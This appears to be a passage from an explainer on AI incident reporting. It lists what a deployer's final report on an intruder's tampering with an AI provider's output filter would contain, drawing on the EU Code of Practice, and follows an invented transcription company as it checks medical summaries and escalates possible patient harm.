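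For the final report, Brackwell can borrow a list of contents from the EU Code of Practice, which asks developers to give authorities a timeline, the harm caused, the parties affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it. A version for deployers would cover:

- the confirmed exposure window, and how staff established when it began
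- how the intruder obtained the login, and why one login was enough to change the filter
- how many customers and answers the change affected, with the number that nobody could check
- any injuries or losses that customers have reported, and how Brackwell investigated them
- every correction to the earlier notices
- what Brackwell has changed, with a completion date for anything unfinished
- how long it will keep the altered filter and the logs, which the Code sets at five years or more for incident records

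Larkfield, the invented transcription company, uses Brackwell's model to summarise a hospital's recordings and is one of the 60 customers without stored answers. It forwards the notice to the hospital on the afternoon of 10 March, before checking anything, because clinicians may already be using the summaries. Overnight it runs its own copies of 9,000 summaries through the restored filter, which blocks six. The next morning Larkfield sends the hospital those six with their recordings, so that clinicians can compare the doses. If the hospital finds that a patient took a wrong dose, Larkfield should tell Brackwell the same day. Brackwell may then have to report a serious incident under the EU AI Act, and it can warn the other 399 customers that a patient was affected.
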